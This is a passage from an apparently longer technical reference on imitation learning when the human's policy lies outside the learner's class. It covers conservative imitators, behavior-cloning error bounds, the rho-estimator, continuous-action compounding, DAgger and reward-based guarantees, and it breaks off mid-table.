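The theory behind SafeBayes is narrower than these results suggest. Its main convergence theorem requires the ratio between any two hypotheses' probabilities to stay below a fixed limit, and linear regression violates this condition. The theorem also applies to the average of all the posteriors so far, not to the latest one. Choosing η by ordinary Bayesian methods failed in the same experiments. According to Jewson, a single value of η generally cannot correct the stated uncertainty about every parameter at once.

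He also reviews methods that replace the log loss with another score. For example, a learner that minimized total variation or Hellinger distance would rank the softened B above A. Early versions of both methods needed a separate estimate of the data's distribution and did not scale beyond small problems. All these methods change which member of the class the learner favors or how quickly it settles on one, but none can add a policy that the class does not contain.

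### A rule that no hypothesis contains

The conservative imitator relies on having the true policy among its leading hypotheses. When the others are about to go wrong, the true policy disagrees with them, and this prompts a query. The following example, written for this report, shows what can happen when the true policy is absent.

About one in 6,900 of the letters Vera receives is from a supplier saying that its bank account has changed. Such letters are a common form of fraud, so she always holds her reply until she has telephoned to check. Every hypothesis in the class assigns probability 0.999 to confirming the new account and 0.001 to holding the reply. On all other mail, one of the hypotheses matches Vera's behavior exactly.

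When such a letter arrives, the lowest probabilities that the leading hypotheses assign to the two actions are 0.999 and 0.001. These add up to 1, which leaves no probability for a query, so the imitator never asks and confirms the new account 99.9% of the time. It does this about 145 times in a million letters. Vera would never have done it, and neither would the imitator if her policy had been in the top set.

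The imitator is never corrected because it updates its weights only on choices Vera makes herself. Showing it old mail in advance does not help, since the posterior only compares hypotheses with one another and they all fail equally. If the archive contains 20 of these letters, each one divides every hypothesis's likelihood by 1,000, which leaves their relative weights unchanged. The failure would be obvious from the absolute fit, because each letter adds about 6.9 nats of log loss where Vera's own policy would add none.

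A small disagreement among the hypotheses helps little. Suppose one of the leading hypotheses assigns probability 0.002 instead of 0.001 to holding the reply. The imitator then asks Vera about one such letter in a thousand. If she says to hold the reply, the odds on that hypothesis double. But even if it gained all the weight, the imitator would still confirm 99.8% of the time. Tempering makes no difference, since the weights don't matter when the hypotheses agree.

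The example depends on the class having no policy with the telephone rule. A class of all computable policies would surely include one, and the imitator would ask about these letters as long as that policy stayed in the top set. But the true policy would then have a tiny prior weight, which makes the query bound enormous.

### Does the best approximation's good behavior carry over?

Cohen and colleagues conjecture that an imitator behaves well if the best approximation does. The telephone rule does not refute this, because in that example the best approximation itself confirms the fraudulent accounts. The two arguments below, which are also original to this reference, suggest that the conjecture is right when the approximation is close but can be wrong when it isn't.

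The case in favor compares two runs of the imitator, one in which Vera answers its queries and one in which a stand-in who follows ν exactly answers them. The imitator's own actions and its decisions to ask depend only on the history. If the correspondents also behave the same way in both runs, the runs can diverge only at a query where Vera and the stand-in give different answers.

Suppose that their answers to any query differ by at most ε in total variation and that the imitator asks the stand-in N questions on average. The random choices in the two runs can be matched so that the chance they ever separate is at most N · ε. Therefore

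probability of a bad event with Vera ≤ probability with the stand-in + N · ε.

All the theorems apply to the stand-in ν, because ν is in the class. If ν never does the bad thing, the total risk is at most α/w(ν) + N · ε, where N is the number of queries. In the travel agency simulation the imitator made about 487 queries, so with ε = 0.0001 the extra term would be about 0.05. That is still too large when the bad thing is a catastrophe, but it is much smaller than if ε were added at every step. The query theorem does not limit N, so N could grow without bound over an unlimited future.

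The favorable case of the mixture bound carries over too. If the product of the ratios of Vera's probabilities to ν's, taken over any set of replies, never exceeds c, then every event is at most c times as likely when Vera answers as when the stand-in does. With c = 58, a risk of one in a billion with the stand-in becomes at most about one in 17 million with Vera.

Now suppose the approximation is poor. Vera accepts 51% of invitations. Under one hypothesis she accepts 80%, under the other 20%, and the two start with equal weight. The first is slightly closer to her in KL divergence. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, a hypothesis drops out of the top set once the odds against it pass about 10¹⁴, which happens when the acceptances and refusals among Vera's answers differ by 24. Only one hypothesis then remains in the set, so there is no disagreement, the queries stop and the weights stop changing.

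This is a random walk with a slight upward drift. It has about a 28% chance of reaching −24 before +24, in which case the imitator permanently discards the better hypothesis, after about 535 queries on average. If Vera really accepted 80% of invitations, that chance would be about 4 in 10¹⁵.

This becomes a disaster if the 20% hypothesis also sends confidential files to anyone who asks, while Vera and the 80% hypothesis never do. If the first such request arrives after the queries have stopped, the imitator sends the file with a probability of about 28%, even though the best approximation never would. The earlier inequality still holds but is useless here, because Vera and the 80% hypothesis differ by 0.29 on every invitation.

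Tempering helps with this failure. With η = 0.1, a hypothesis drops out only when the difference reaches 233, and the chance of discarding the better hypothesis falls to about one in 11,000. The average number of queries rises to about 11,600. That increase may be acceptable, but nobody could choose η this way without already knowing how the class was wrong.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

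An ordinary hypothesis has to give a probability for everything, including situations it models badly. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory associated with the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, drops this requirement by making each hypothesis a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Such a hypothesis can be precise about some parts of the world and leave others unspecified. A cautious decision-maker judges each plan by its worst expected result over the set. Realizability becomes much easier to satisfy, because the true distribution only has to lie in one of the sets.

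The telephone rule shows why this is attractive. Suppose a hypothesis has Vera accepting 90% of invitations but allows any response to a change of bank account. The lowest probability in the set is then zero for both confirming and holding. If the conservative imitator treated every member of the set as one of its leading hypotheses, all the probability would be left over, so it would ask Vera every time. It would do so without having learned her rule, because the hypothesis leaves open how she handles these letters.

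Someone still has to decide which matters to leave open. A set that contains every possible policy is certain to contain Vera's, but an imitator that used it would ask about every letter, while a set that left open only the wording of her greetings would not protect against fraud. Learning is also difficult, because a set of distributions gives a range of probabilities to Vera's past replies, and it is not obvious how much weight the set should gain or lose when she answers. The theorems of Cohen and colleagues cover only hypotheses that give each action a single probability, so they don't apply to an imitator that learns with such sets.

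In the online discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post that introduced the conservative imitator, one commenter thought that a useful safety result would probably have to give up realizability. The commenter mentioned Kosoy's suggestion that infra-Bayesianism could handle the non-realizable case, but was "fairly uncertain whether that is actually going to work." A defender of the approach replied that an infra-Bayesian hypothesis would model only those parts of reality that the available computing power allows, but conceded that some details were unfinished and that fully specifying the right prior over such hypotheses would be most of the way to building artificial general intelligence.

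## Theorems on behavior cloning when the policy class is too small

If the class is too small, the single policy that behavior cloning returns has to differ from Vera's somewhere. The harm depends on how this difference grows over a long sequence and on whether the learner finds the best policy in the class or a much worse one.

### One mistake and everything after it

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the older bound that can grow with the square of the horizon H. Suppose Vera always does the same thing in the same situation, and each reply can earn up to one point. Let ε be the imitator's average probability of a wrong reply in the situations that Vera's threads reach. Then the imitator's expected total is at most H²ε below hers.

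1. Until its first mistake, the imitator has done exactly what Vera would have done, so it faces the same situations she would. Up to that point, ε describes its risk correctly.
2. The probability of at least one mistake in a thread is at most the sum of the error probabilities over all H replies, which is Hε.
3. After a mistake, ε says nothing, because the thread may have entered a situation that never occurs in Vera's mail. At worst the imitator loses every remaining point, which is at most H.
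4. The expected loss is therefore at most Hε · H.

With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 10 points out of 100. If mistakes are equally likely at every reply and each one ruins the rest of the thread, the actual loss is about 4.9 points, because the first mistake comes halfway through on average. If each mistake lost only one point, the loss would be 0.1 points.

The same ε can cause a much smaller loss when the errors are concentrated in a few threads. Suppose one thread in 1,000 is in French, and the imitator gets every reply in it wrong but makes no other mistakes. Then ε is still 0.001, but the loss is at most 0.1 points because only one thread in 1,000 is affected.

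The bound also combines statistical error and misspecification in a single number, ε. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) bounds the statistical part for behavior cloning of a deterministic demonstrator. Its bound is of order |S|H²/N, where |S| is the number of possible situations and N is the number of demonstrations. The learner can store a separate action for every situation, so realizability holds and all of its error is statistical. With 1,000 situations and H = 100, the bound is about 10 points after a million demonstrations and 0.1 after 100 million. More data does not remove the misspecification part. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) states the Ross–Bagnell bound for unlimited data, and it still includes the H²ε term.

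A developer who knows only ε can't tell which of the two is the cause, or whether the class contained a much better policy that training didn't select.

### How log loss passes over the best policy

Rohatgi and colleagues study this last problem through C_apx, the approximation factor defined earlier. The bound on the loss in score grows with the square root of C_apx. If the best policy is at squared distance 0.0001, a factor of 1 means that a score between 0 and 1 can fall by at most 0.01, while a factor of 1,000 allows a fall of up to 0.32. Under realizability the best distance is zero, so the factor has no effect, which is why the guarantee for behavior cloning could avoid the horizon.

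Their main example shows that the factor can grow in proportion to H. Here is a version of it with concrete numbers. Vera fills in forms that have 1,000 yes-or-no boxes, so H = 1,000. She ticks yes in every box, except on forms from one rare client, which make up one in 20,000. On those she ticks no in every box. One form in ten is marked urgent, which makes no difference to her. The class contains two policies:

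- Policy A matches Vera except on the rare client's forms, where it ticks every box at random.
- Policy B handles the rare client perfectly, but on urgent forms it gets the first box wrong 20% of the time.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Forms with an error | 0.005% | 2% |
| Squared Hellinger distance from Vera | 0.0001 | 0.021 |
| Average log loss per form, in nats | 0.035 | 0.022 |

Behavior cloning minimizes log loss, so with enough forms it chooses policy B, even though B's squared distance is about 211 times A's. In general, when the best policy has squared distance ε², the learned policy's squared distance in examples of this kind rises to order min(1, ε²H). With ε² = 0.0001 and H = 1,000, that is 0.1. B's squared distance is 0.021 rather than 0.1 because of constant factors.

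This happens because log loss adds up over the boxes. On a form from the rare client, A incurs a loss of log 2 on each of 1,000 boxes, or 693 nats in total. Hellinger distance treats the whole form as one outcome, so it has a fixed maximum however many boxes the form has. A's failure on such a form is therefore about 3,100 times as large as B's error on an urgent one under log loss, and about 9.5 times as large under squared Hellinger distance. If the forms had fewer than about 640 boxes, the same learner would choose A from the same two policies.

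Log loss fails completely when a single zero probability rules out a good policy, as happened to imitator B. Suppose A is wrongly certain that she will tick yes in the rare client's first box, and the only other policy in the class, C, flips a coin for every box on every form. After the first form from the rare client, behavior cloning chooses C, which gets almost every form wrong. The approximation factor is about 20,000, and it grows without limit as the client becomes rarer.

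Behavior cloning is protected when some policy in the class is close to Vera's in χ²-divergence, which is the average over her threads of the ratio of her probability to the policy's, minus 1. Rohatgi and colleagues cite a bound by Foster and colleagues that uses this divergence as its misspecification term. This is a very demanding requirement. The original policy A ticks at random on a rare client's form, where the ratio is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so its divergence is around 10²⁹⁷ even though A is wrong on only one form in 20,000.

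### How bad it can get, and two repairs

A typical neural network never gives any action a probability of exactly zero, and this makes a finite guarantee possible. Let W be the largest ratio, at any single step, between the probability Vera gives an action and the probability that some policy in the class gives it. If every policy gives every action a probability of at least one in a million, W is at most a million. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor, behavior cloning satisfies

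squared distance of the learned policy ≤ [log(|Π|/δ) + log W · log(1/δ)] / n + (H log W / δ) × squared distance of the best policy.

The approximation factor is thus of order H log W/δ. The log W appears because an action to which the policy gives very little probability can increase the log loss by as much as log W. The H appears, as with the French threads, because a thread that goes wrong at every step counts H times in a sum over steps but only once in the distance between whole threads.

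For H = 1,000, W = 10⁶ and δ = 0.05, the factor is about 276,000, even if the hidden constant is 1. Squared Hellinger distance never exceeds 2, so the bound is informative only if the best policy is within about 0.000007 of Vera in that distance. The factor is still much smaller than the roughly W^H that a cruder argument would give.

The δ in the denominator accounts for unlucky samples. If Vera's record has only 700 forms, there is about a 3.4% chance that one of them comes from the rare client. A's log loss on that form is 693 nats, while B's total loss on the roughly 70 urgent forms is only about 16, so that one form makes behavior cloning choose B. Plain behavior cloning can't avoid this problem in general. Its error bound must include either a factor of 1/δ or a statistical error that grows with H.

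Splitting the data solves this part of the problem. The learner runs behavior cloning separately on several batches to get a short list of candidate policies. It then compares the candidates on fresh batches, using a method that one unusual thread can't dominate. It is very unlikely that every batch was unlucky. The factor falls to order H log W, with little extra computation.

The second repair deals with W, but it requires the demonstrator's probabilities. The learner replaces each policy π in the log loss with a blend, (1 − λ)π + λπ*, where λ is tiny. Since the blend always includes a little of the true policy, no action can add more than log(1/λ) to the loss. With 1,000 steps and 10,000 threads, the recommended λ is 10⁻¹⁰, which limits the loss from one action to 23 nats. This could work when a small language model imitates a larger one, because the larger model outputs its probabilities,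 but Vera can't report hers.

### An estimator with a constant factor

Neither repair removes the H. A statistical method called the ρ-estimator does, which shows that the recordings contain enough information to find a nearly best policy and that log loss fails to use it. Rohatgi and colleagues adapt it to imitation from the work of the statisticians Yannick Baraud and Lucien Birgé. It compares policies in pairs:

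1. Take a policy π and a rival π′. For each recorded thread, compute the ratio r between the probability π gives to Vera's replies in the whole thread and the probability π′ gives to them.
2. Convert the ratio to τ(r) = (√(1/r) − 1) / (√(1/r) + 1). This lies between −1 and 1. It is negative when π fits the thread better than the rival does and positive when it fits worse.
3. Add up τ over all the threads.
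4. For each π, find the rival that gives it the highest total.
5. Choose the π for which this highest total is lowest.

If we replaced τ with −log r, the choice of rival would no longer matter and the procedure would reduce to behavior cloning. The main difference is that τ is bounded, so no thread can count for more than 1, however improbable it is.

In the forms example, A scores almost +1 against B on a form from the rare client, where A's log loss was 693 nats. On an urgent form, A gives Vera's ticks probability 1 and B gives them 0.8, so r is 1.25 and τ is about −0.056. The two policies agree on all other forms, so τ is zero there. The average is 0.00005 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.056, or about −0.0055, so A beats B. A's highest total is therefore zero, from the comparison with itself, and the ρ-estimator chooses A.

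The proof that the factor is constant relies on an inequality relating τ to Hellinger distance. Let d(π) denote the squared Hellinger distance from π to Vera, halved so that it runs from 0 to 1. The average of τ for π against π′ is at most 4d(π) − (3/8)d(π′) and at least (3/8)d(π) − 4d(π′).

Let π₀ be the best policy in the class. By the upper limit, its average against any rival is at most 4d(π₀). The chosen policy's worst average is no higher than that, so its average against π₀ in particular is at most 4d(π₀). The lower limit then gives (3/8)d(chosen) − 4d(π₀) ≤ 4d(π₀), and therefore

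d(chosen) ≤ (64/3) · d(π₀).

With unlimited data, the approximation factor is at most about 21 for threads of any length. The finite-sample proof gives a factor of 68, plus a statistical error of the usual order, log(|Π|/δ)/n. This proof does not assume that Vera's policy is in the class.

The ρ-estimator isn't the safer choice for every purpose. Suppose the rare client's forms are the dangerous ones, where ticking yes releases money to a fraudster. Policy B handles them perfectly, and A gets them wrong almost every time. The ρ-estimator chooses A because it limits each form's influence, and its guarantee is in Hellinger distance, where an error on one form in 20,000 is trivial, however disastrous the result. Log loss chose B because it gives enormous weight to rare events to which a policy assigns very low probability. This weighting makes log loss worse at finding the closest policy but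 happens to help with safety here, although its guarantee doesn't ensure that.

The practical obstacle to using the ρ-estimator is computation. Comparing every pair is easy for a short list of candidates, which is how the batch-splitting method above uses it. A million policies, however, form about a trillion ordered pairs. With a neural network, the learner would have to search simultaneously for the best policy and the most damaging rival, using a product of H ratios for every thread.

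### Why learning step by step is not enough

Log loss is easy to optimize because it is a sum with one term for each step. Rohatgi and colleagues use a guessing game to prove that no sum of this kind can avoid the factor of H in the worst case.

Vera has a secret string of H bits and always writes it out, one bit per step. Each thread begins with a random string of H bits, which she ignores. The learner has to pick a separate rule for every step, and each available rule is based on a guess at Vera's entire string. The rule for step h writes bit h of its guess, unless the random string at the start of the thread equals that guess, in which case it writes an error mark.

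The best policy uses Vera's true string as its guess at every step, so it fails only when the thread begins with that string, which happens with probability 2^(−H). A step-by-step learner has to fix the rule for step h from only the first h bits. It can match those bits but has to guess the rest, and half the time the next bit contradicts the guess and forces a new one. After H steps it has used about H/2 different guesses, and each adds another opening string on which it fails. The proof shows that every learner of this type has a factor of at least H/8, even with unlimited data.

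But the best policy in this construction fails with probability 2^(−H). At H = 1,000 that is about 10⁻³⁰¹, and even 500 times that is too small to observe. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a stronger construction as an open problem. The theorem also concerns classes with a separate rule for each step, while most neural networks share their parameters across steps. So it doesn't rule out a step-by-step method that does well whenever the misspecification is large enough to matter. The forms example does rule this out for ordinary log loss, because its errors are of realistic size.

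### When a better policy is too hard to find

A fast learner that looks at whole threads would avoid both problems. To find out whether one could exist, Rohatgi and colleagues study autoregressive linear models, a simplified form of language model. The probability of the next word is proportional to exp(θ · φ), where φ is a fixed list of numerical features of the text so far and the candidate word, and θ is the list of weights to be learned. A real language model computes its word probabilities similarly at its last stage, but it also learns the features. Behavior cloning is fast for autoregressive linear models and, with batch splitting, has a factor of order H.

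The negative result depends on the difficulty of learning parity with noise, a standard problem in cryptography. Someone picks a hidden subset of n positions. The learner sees many random n-bit strings, each labeled by whether the number of 1s in the hidden positions is odd or even, but a constant share of the labels, say a quarter, are wrong. If every label were right, simple algebra would reveal the subset. With the errors, the fastest known algorithm takes time 2^(O(n/log n)). The result assumes that no algorithm does much better, even if it only has to distinguish these labels from coin flips. Cryptographers already rely on this assumption, though often in a weaker form.

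If the assumption holds, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than every fixed power of H (assuming at least as many features as steps). This rules out constant and log H factors. In the proof, the demonstrator reads a random string and writes H bits, each very slightly more likely than not to match a hidden parity of that string. Each bit is nearly a coin flip, so a linear model with small weights can approximate it well for most strings. But many bits together can reveal the parity. If each of 10,000 bits matches it with probability 0.505, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time. A learner that came close to the best approximation of the whole sequence would therefore have to find the hidden parity, which it can't do quickly under the assumption.

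The result applies even to learners that return something other than a linear model or can call on a perfect maximum-likelihood solver. It doesn't cover learners that see the demonstrator's probabilities, and it doesn't rule out a factor such as √H. It is also a worst-case result, so it rules out only a proof that covers every possible demonstrator. A fast method might still imitate Vera well, because her letters don't contain hidden noisy parities.

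When there are only two possible tokens, as with the boxes on Vera's forms, more computation can in principle reduce the factor. The learner cuts each sequence into blocks of K steps and applies a relaxed version of the ρ-estimator to each block. The factor is constant within a block, so it is of order H/K for the whole sequence. For any fixed K, the running time is polynomial in H, but it grows extremely fast with K. With H = 1,000 and K = 10, the factor would fall from about 1,000 to about 100. But if we set the unstated constants to 1 and ask for an accuracy of 0.01, the theorem requires roughly 10⁸³ training sequences, so no one could use the method as it stands.

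All of these factors have a more basic problem when applied to language. They multiply the squared distance between the human and the best policy in the class, which may already be close to its maximum of 2 for long texts. Suppose the best model differs from a human writer by a squared Hellinger distance of 0.01 on each word, independently of the others. Over 1,000 words, the squared distance is 1.99. Even a factor of 1 then gives no useful guarantee, although the model may write good letters. Rohatgi and colleagues doubt that their measure of misspecification is meaningful for training on large text collections, and ask whether a more natural one would still support guarantees when the misspecification is large.

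### Steering wheels instead of words

So far every action has come from a finite list. A car or a robot arm has a continuous range of actions, and an imitator will almost never reproduce one exactly. The first-mistake argument then fails, because the imitator makes a tiny mistake at the first step. Total variation also becomes useless for comparing deterministic drivers. A driver who always steers 2.00 degrees and one who always steers 2.01 are at the maximum distance of 1.

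Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that with continuous actions the error can grow exponentially with the horizon, whereas with discrete tokens it grows at most polynomially. If the system being controlled may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid this, even when the system is smooth and deterministic. Exponential growth can also occur when both the system and the expert are stable and smooth, if the imitator's policy is similarly simple.

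A toy example shows how an imitator can destabilize a stable system. Without steering, a car's distance from the center of its lane halves at every step. The human driver starts in the center, so the recordings contain no drift and no steering. An imitator that steers outward by 0.6 times the car's offset fits these recordings perfectly, because the recorded offset is always zero. But when this imitator drives, the offset grows by a factor of 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 at every step. If a gust of wind moves the car by one millimeter, the offset reaches nearly 14 meters after 100 steps.

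The driver's policy, which is to leave the wheel alone, may well be in the class, but the recordings don't distinguish it from the dangerous one. Recordings that included some drift would have shown how the driver responds, and the outward-steering policy would have fit them badly. This agrees with a result from Simchowitz and colleagues, who prove that plain behavior cloning avoids compounding errors when the expert's data are spread out enough. They also find evidence that more sophisticated policy representations can reduce the compounding.

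Many robotics systems round continuous actions to discrete ones. The software divides each action dimension's range into bins, gives each bin a token, and trains a language-model-style network to predict the tokens. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) analyzes this practice. Rounding is a form of misspecification. If the software can steer only in whole degrees and the driver steers 2.4 degrees, no policy in the class matches her, and more recordings don't change that.

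They prove that the damage from rounding grows only polynomially with the horizon under two conditions. The first is that the system is stable, meaning that the effect of a small difference in action fades. In the strongest version of this condition, a difference of size u made k steps ago shifts the current state by at most C · ηᵏ · u, with η below 1. Rounding to whole degrees causes errors of at most half a degree. If C = 1 and η = 0.9, all past rounding errors together shift the state by at most 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 units, however long the drive. If η were above 1, there would be no such limit.

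The second condition is smoothness, which means that the probabilities of the rounded actions change only slightly when the state changes slightly. A perfectly consistent driver can violate this. If she steers 2.49 degrees at one point on the road and 2.51 a few centimeters further on, the rounded action jumps from 2 to 3, and the total variation distance between the two action distributions is 1. If her steering instead varied around its average with a standard deviation of one degree, the same change in the average would give a distance of less than 0.01. A relaxed form of the condition ignores differences below a chosen size, so it can tolerate jumps between neighboring bins.

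The rounding method also matters. With evenly spaced bins, the error is small for every action. Some systems instead learn a set of representative actions from the recordings, which makes the average error small on the demonstrator's data. Cao and Xie show that such a scheme can look accurate on those data but violate the smoothness condition and perform far worse than the demonstrator once the imitator is in control. They propose an additional step, based on a model of the system's dynamics, that removes the need for smoothness and reduces the dependence on the horizon. They also prove lower bounds that depend on both the number of recordings and the size of the rounding error, and behavior cloning generally matches these bounds.

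## Theorems on what interaction with the human or the environment restores

Behavior cloning learns only from recordings, which don't include the situations that its own mistakes create. The software can query Vera about those situations if she is available during training, or at least try out replies and observe the results if she isn't. Neither kind of interaction adds her policy to the software's policy class, but both can reveal which of its unavoidable errors have serious consequences.

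### Asking about the learner's own mistakes

Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed the best-known method of this kind, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), in 2011. It works in rounds:

1. Train a policy on Vera's old threads.
2. Let the policy answer mail for a while, and record every situation it reaches.
3. Ask Vera what she would have replied in each of those situations.
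4. Add her answers to all the data so far, retrain, and go back to step 2.

The guarantee comes from the theory of online learning. With a suitable loss, retraining on everything collected so far has "no regret". This means that over many rounds the policies' average error approaches ε, the error rate of the single policy in the class that does best on all the collected situations. At least one of the trained policies does no worse than the average, so its error rate is about ε or less in the situations it reaches itself.

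This argument doesn't require Vera's policy to be in the class. But ε depends on the threads that the software's own replies produce, so ε will be large if early versions get into threads that no policy in the class can handle.

Turning an error rate into a score takes one more step, an identity that *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* calls the performance difference lemma. Let Q(situation, reply) be the expected total score if the thread continues with that reply and Vera writes everything afterwards. Then

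Vera's score − imitator's score = sum over the H replies of the average of Q(Vera's reply) − Q(imitator's reply),

where the averages are over situations the imitator reaches. Each term is the cost of one wrong reply if Vera takes over immediately afterwards. If that cost is never more than μ, the total shortfall is at most μHε. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, call μ the recoverability coefficient.

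With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the older bound for behavior cloning allowed a loss of 10 points out of 100. If Vera can repair any single mistake with a loss of one point, DAgger's bound is 0.1 points. If one mistake can ruin a whole thread, μ is 100 and the bound is 10 points again. The benefit therefore depends on how far mistakes can be repaired, and a catastrophe is more or less by definition a mistake that nobody can repair.

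DAgger also requires the software to send its replies, including the mistaken ones. If it only drafts them, correspondents can't react to them, so the software never reaches the later situations that Vera is supposed to label.

### When the human knows something the software doesn't

Vera's paper diary causes a worse problem once threads are longer than one reply. Suppose her diary is equally likely to be clear or full each week. She accepts every invitation in a clear week and declines every one in a full week. Each evening a colleague sends a note guessing which kind of week it is, and the guess is right 80% of the time. The software receives the letters and the notes but not the diary.

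In Vera's old threads, her second reply of the week always matches her first, regardless of the notes. A policy that chooses its first reply at random and repeats it all week fits this record perfectly. When the software uses this policy, it treats its own random acceptance as evidence that the week is clear, and in half of all weeks all its replies are wrong.

Pedro Ortega and colleagues analyzed this kind of self-delusion in *Shaking the Foundations* (2021). When Vera accepts, her acceptance shows that her diary is clear, so the probability of a clear week rises to 1. When the software accepts, the probability should stay at 0.5, because the software had no information about the diary. The remedy is to treat the learner's own actions as interventions, which change what happens next but give no evidence about hidden causes.

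The notes then become useful. If the software has accepted and the first note suggests a full week, the probability of a clear week is 0.2. Vera always kept accepting after a mistaken note, so a policy trained on her old threads learns to ignore the notes. If the software instead asks her about threads it began itself, as DAgger does, she declines 80% of the time after such a note, and the retrained policy learns to use the notes. After five evenings, most of the notes are wrong in only about 6% of weeks.

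Gokul Swamy and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022). They show that when the history gradually reveals what the expert knew from the start, learners trained on their own behavior do better than learners trained only on recordings. The first reply of the week is still a coin flip, and the only ways to improve it are to ask Vera before sending it or to give the software her diary.

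### Good answers that the human rarely gives

DAgger's advantage comes from long threads. With a single reply (H = 1), a mistake can't lead the imitator into unfamiliar situations later, and asking Vera what she would say just produces another demonstration. Yet Zhang and colleagues prove that even at H = 1, learning from recordings can be very slow if the human is outside the class.

In a concrete example of their construction, Vera answers 20 equally common kinds of legal question. In 99% of cases she writes a long derivation, which the software is too small to produce. In the other 1% she gives a short answer, always the correct one of the two possible for that kind of question. The software can give only short answers, so its class has 2²⁰ policies, one of which always gives the correct answer.

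That policy is hard to find. The correct short answer to a given kind of question appears in only one recorded thread in 2,000. After 2,000 threads, the learner has not seen it for about 37% of the kinds of question and has to guess, so its error rate is about 18%. If Vera always gave short answers, the same record would contain about 100 examples of each answer.

The theorem expresses this with a coverage coefficient, C. It is the largest ratio between the probability that the best policy in the class gives to an answer and the probability that Vera gives to it, which is 1/0.01 = 100 here. For any method that learns from N recordings, some problem exists in which the expected shortfall is at least of order

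min(1, C · log|Π| / N).

Under realizability, the best policy can be Vera's own, and C is 1. When her policy is outside the class, C can be arbitrarily large even though both she and the best available policy score perfectly. The construction that shows this is extreme, because her derivations contain no hint about the short answers, whereas a real derivation would usually end with the answer.

The difficulty goes away if the software can propose a short answer and learn the probability that Vera would give it. That probability is 0.01 if the answer is correct and zero otherwise, so 20 proposals settle all 20 questions. Zhang and colleagues assume this kind of access because such probabilities can be read from a language model when it is used to train a smaller one. Vera can't report a probability of 0.01, but in this example she would only need to say whether she would ever give the proposed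 answer.

The software must also be able to produce the right answer. The finite-sample theorem for online learning has a coverage coefficient that compares the best policy with the software's starting model instead of with Vera. This comparison is usually better because the starting model is more likely than Vera to produce answers in the software's own style.

### Reward without likeness

When does a human's approval lead a limited imitator to good behavior? Zhang and colleagues split the teacher's signal into parts. Let f be a function that turns the teacher's probability for an answer into a score, such as its logarithm. Then write

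f(teacher's probability) = α · reward + h + b.

Here α measures how strongly the teacher's preferences follow the reward, h is everything else the teacher prefers, such as brevity, and b depends only on the question. This split is always possible. The assumption is that, among policies in the class within ε of the best average signal, none gains more than δ from h compared with the best policy. The shortfall in reward is then at most

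(ε + δ) / α.

The proof subtracts the average signal of one policy from that of the other. The b terms cancel, and rearranging gives the bound. If α is 5, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.5, the shortfall is at most 0.12. If δ is 4, because a policy can win approval through brevity alone, the bound rises to 0.82.

The condition holds when the teacher cares about little except the reward. It also holds when the teacher has other preferences that the student can't act on. For example, a strong teacher may prefer short solutions, but if every good student policy needs long solutions, that preference doesn't affect which student policy is best.

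A two-dimensional example shows the difference this makes. An action is a point (x, y), and its reward is 1 if y is at least zero and 0 otherwise. The teacher's actions follow a normal distribution centered at (−2, 2), with standard deviation 1 in each direction. Two students have the same spread but can only use certain centers, and each chooses the center that minimizes the KL divergence from its own distribution to the teacher's.

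| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed centers | x = 0, any y | x = y |
| Chosen center | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |
| KL divergence to the teacher, in nats | 2 | 4 |
| Average reward | 0.977 | 0.5 |

The teacher's average reward is also 0.977. Student A can't match the teacher's x, but x has no effect on the reward. Student B can match one coordinate more closely only by matching the other less closely. Its class contains a policy that scores 0.977, centered at (2, 2), but that policy is 8 nats from the teacher, further than the one the student selects.

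Student A does as well as the teacher but behaves quite differently. The total variation distance between them is 0.68, so a guarantee based on distance would allow reward to fall by up to 0.68, although the actual fall is zero.

A guarantee about one reward function is much less reassuring for a safety argument that depends on the student behaving like the teacher. Suppose that actions with x above zero do some harm that the reward doesn't count. The teacher causes this harm 2.3% of the time and student A causes it 50% of the time, yet they earn exactly the same reward. The guarantee covers only the harms included in the reward function. To use it as a safety guarantee, someone would have to write down everything that Vera avoids, which imitation was supposed to make unnecessary.

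The student still resembles the teacher somewhat, because the KL divergence here puts the student first, the opposite of behavior cloning. The divergence is therefore infinite if the student ever does something that the teacher never does. This protects only weakly against events that the teacher rarely causes. At a divergence of 2 nats, an event that the teacher causes once in a million times could still happen about 18% of the time with the student.

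Interaction also doesn't seem to help much with finding the policy closest to Vera. Zhang and colleagues point out that, computation aside, the ρ-estimator already does this from recordings with optimal sample complexity. They conclude that the advantage of interaction is in finding a policy with more reward.

### Learning what a choice is worth

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* still assumes realizability, but it requires the learner's class of candidate value functions to contain the expert's Q, as defined above, and does not require her policy to be in any class.

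This can be a much weaker requirement. Suppose Vera faces 1,000 kinds of letter, each with two equally good replies, and chooses between them by a fixed private habit. Her policy could be any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, but they all have the same value function. Many policies can also share a value function when she responds to details that don't affect the outcome. In one family of problems in the paper, any policy class that covers every possible expert must be exponentially large, but a two-dimensional class of value functions is enough.

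The algorithm, OVI, learns the replies in order. For the first reply, and then for each later one, it does the following:

1. Use the policies it has already fixed for the earlier replies to reach new situations, and ask Vera for her reply in each.
2. Find the candidate value function that makes her replies look best compared with the current policy's.
3. Shift the current policy's probabilities toward the replies that this function favors.
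4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and keep the average of the resulting policies.

By the end, no function in the class makes Vera look much better than the learned policy. The proof needs realizability here to ensure that her true value function is in the class. By the performance difference lemma, her true advantage over the learned policy must then be small too.

Two further theorems in the paper show that both the questions and the values are necessary. The table summarizes when a learner can succeed with a number of samples that grows only logarithmically with the size of the class and polynomially with the horizon and the accuracy.

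| What the class must contain | From recordings only | With questions to the expert |
|---|---|---|
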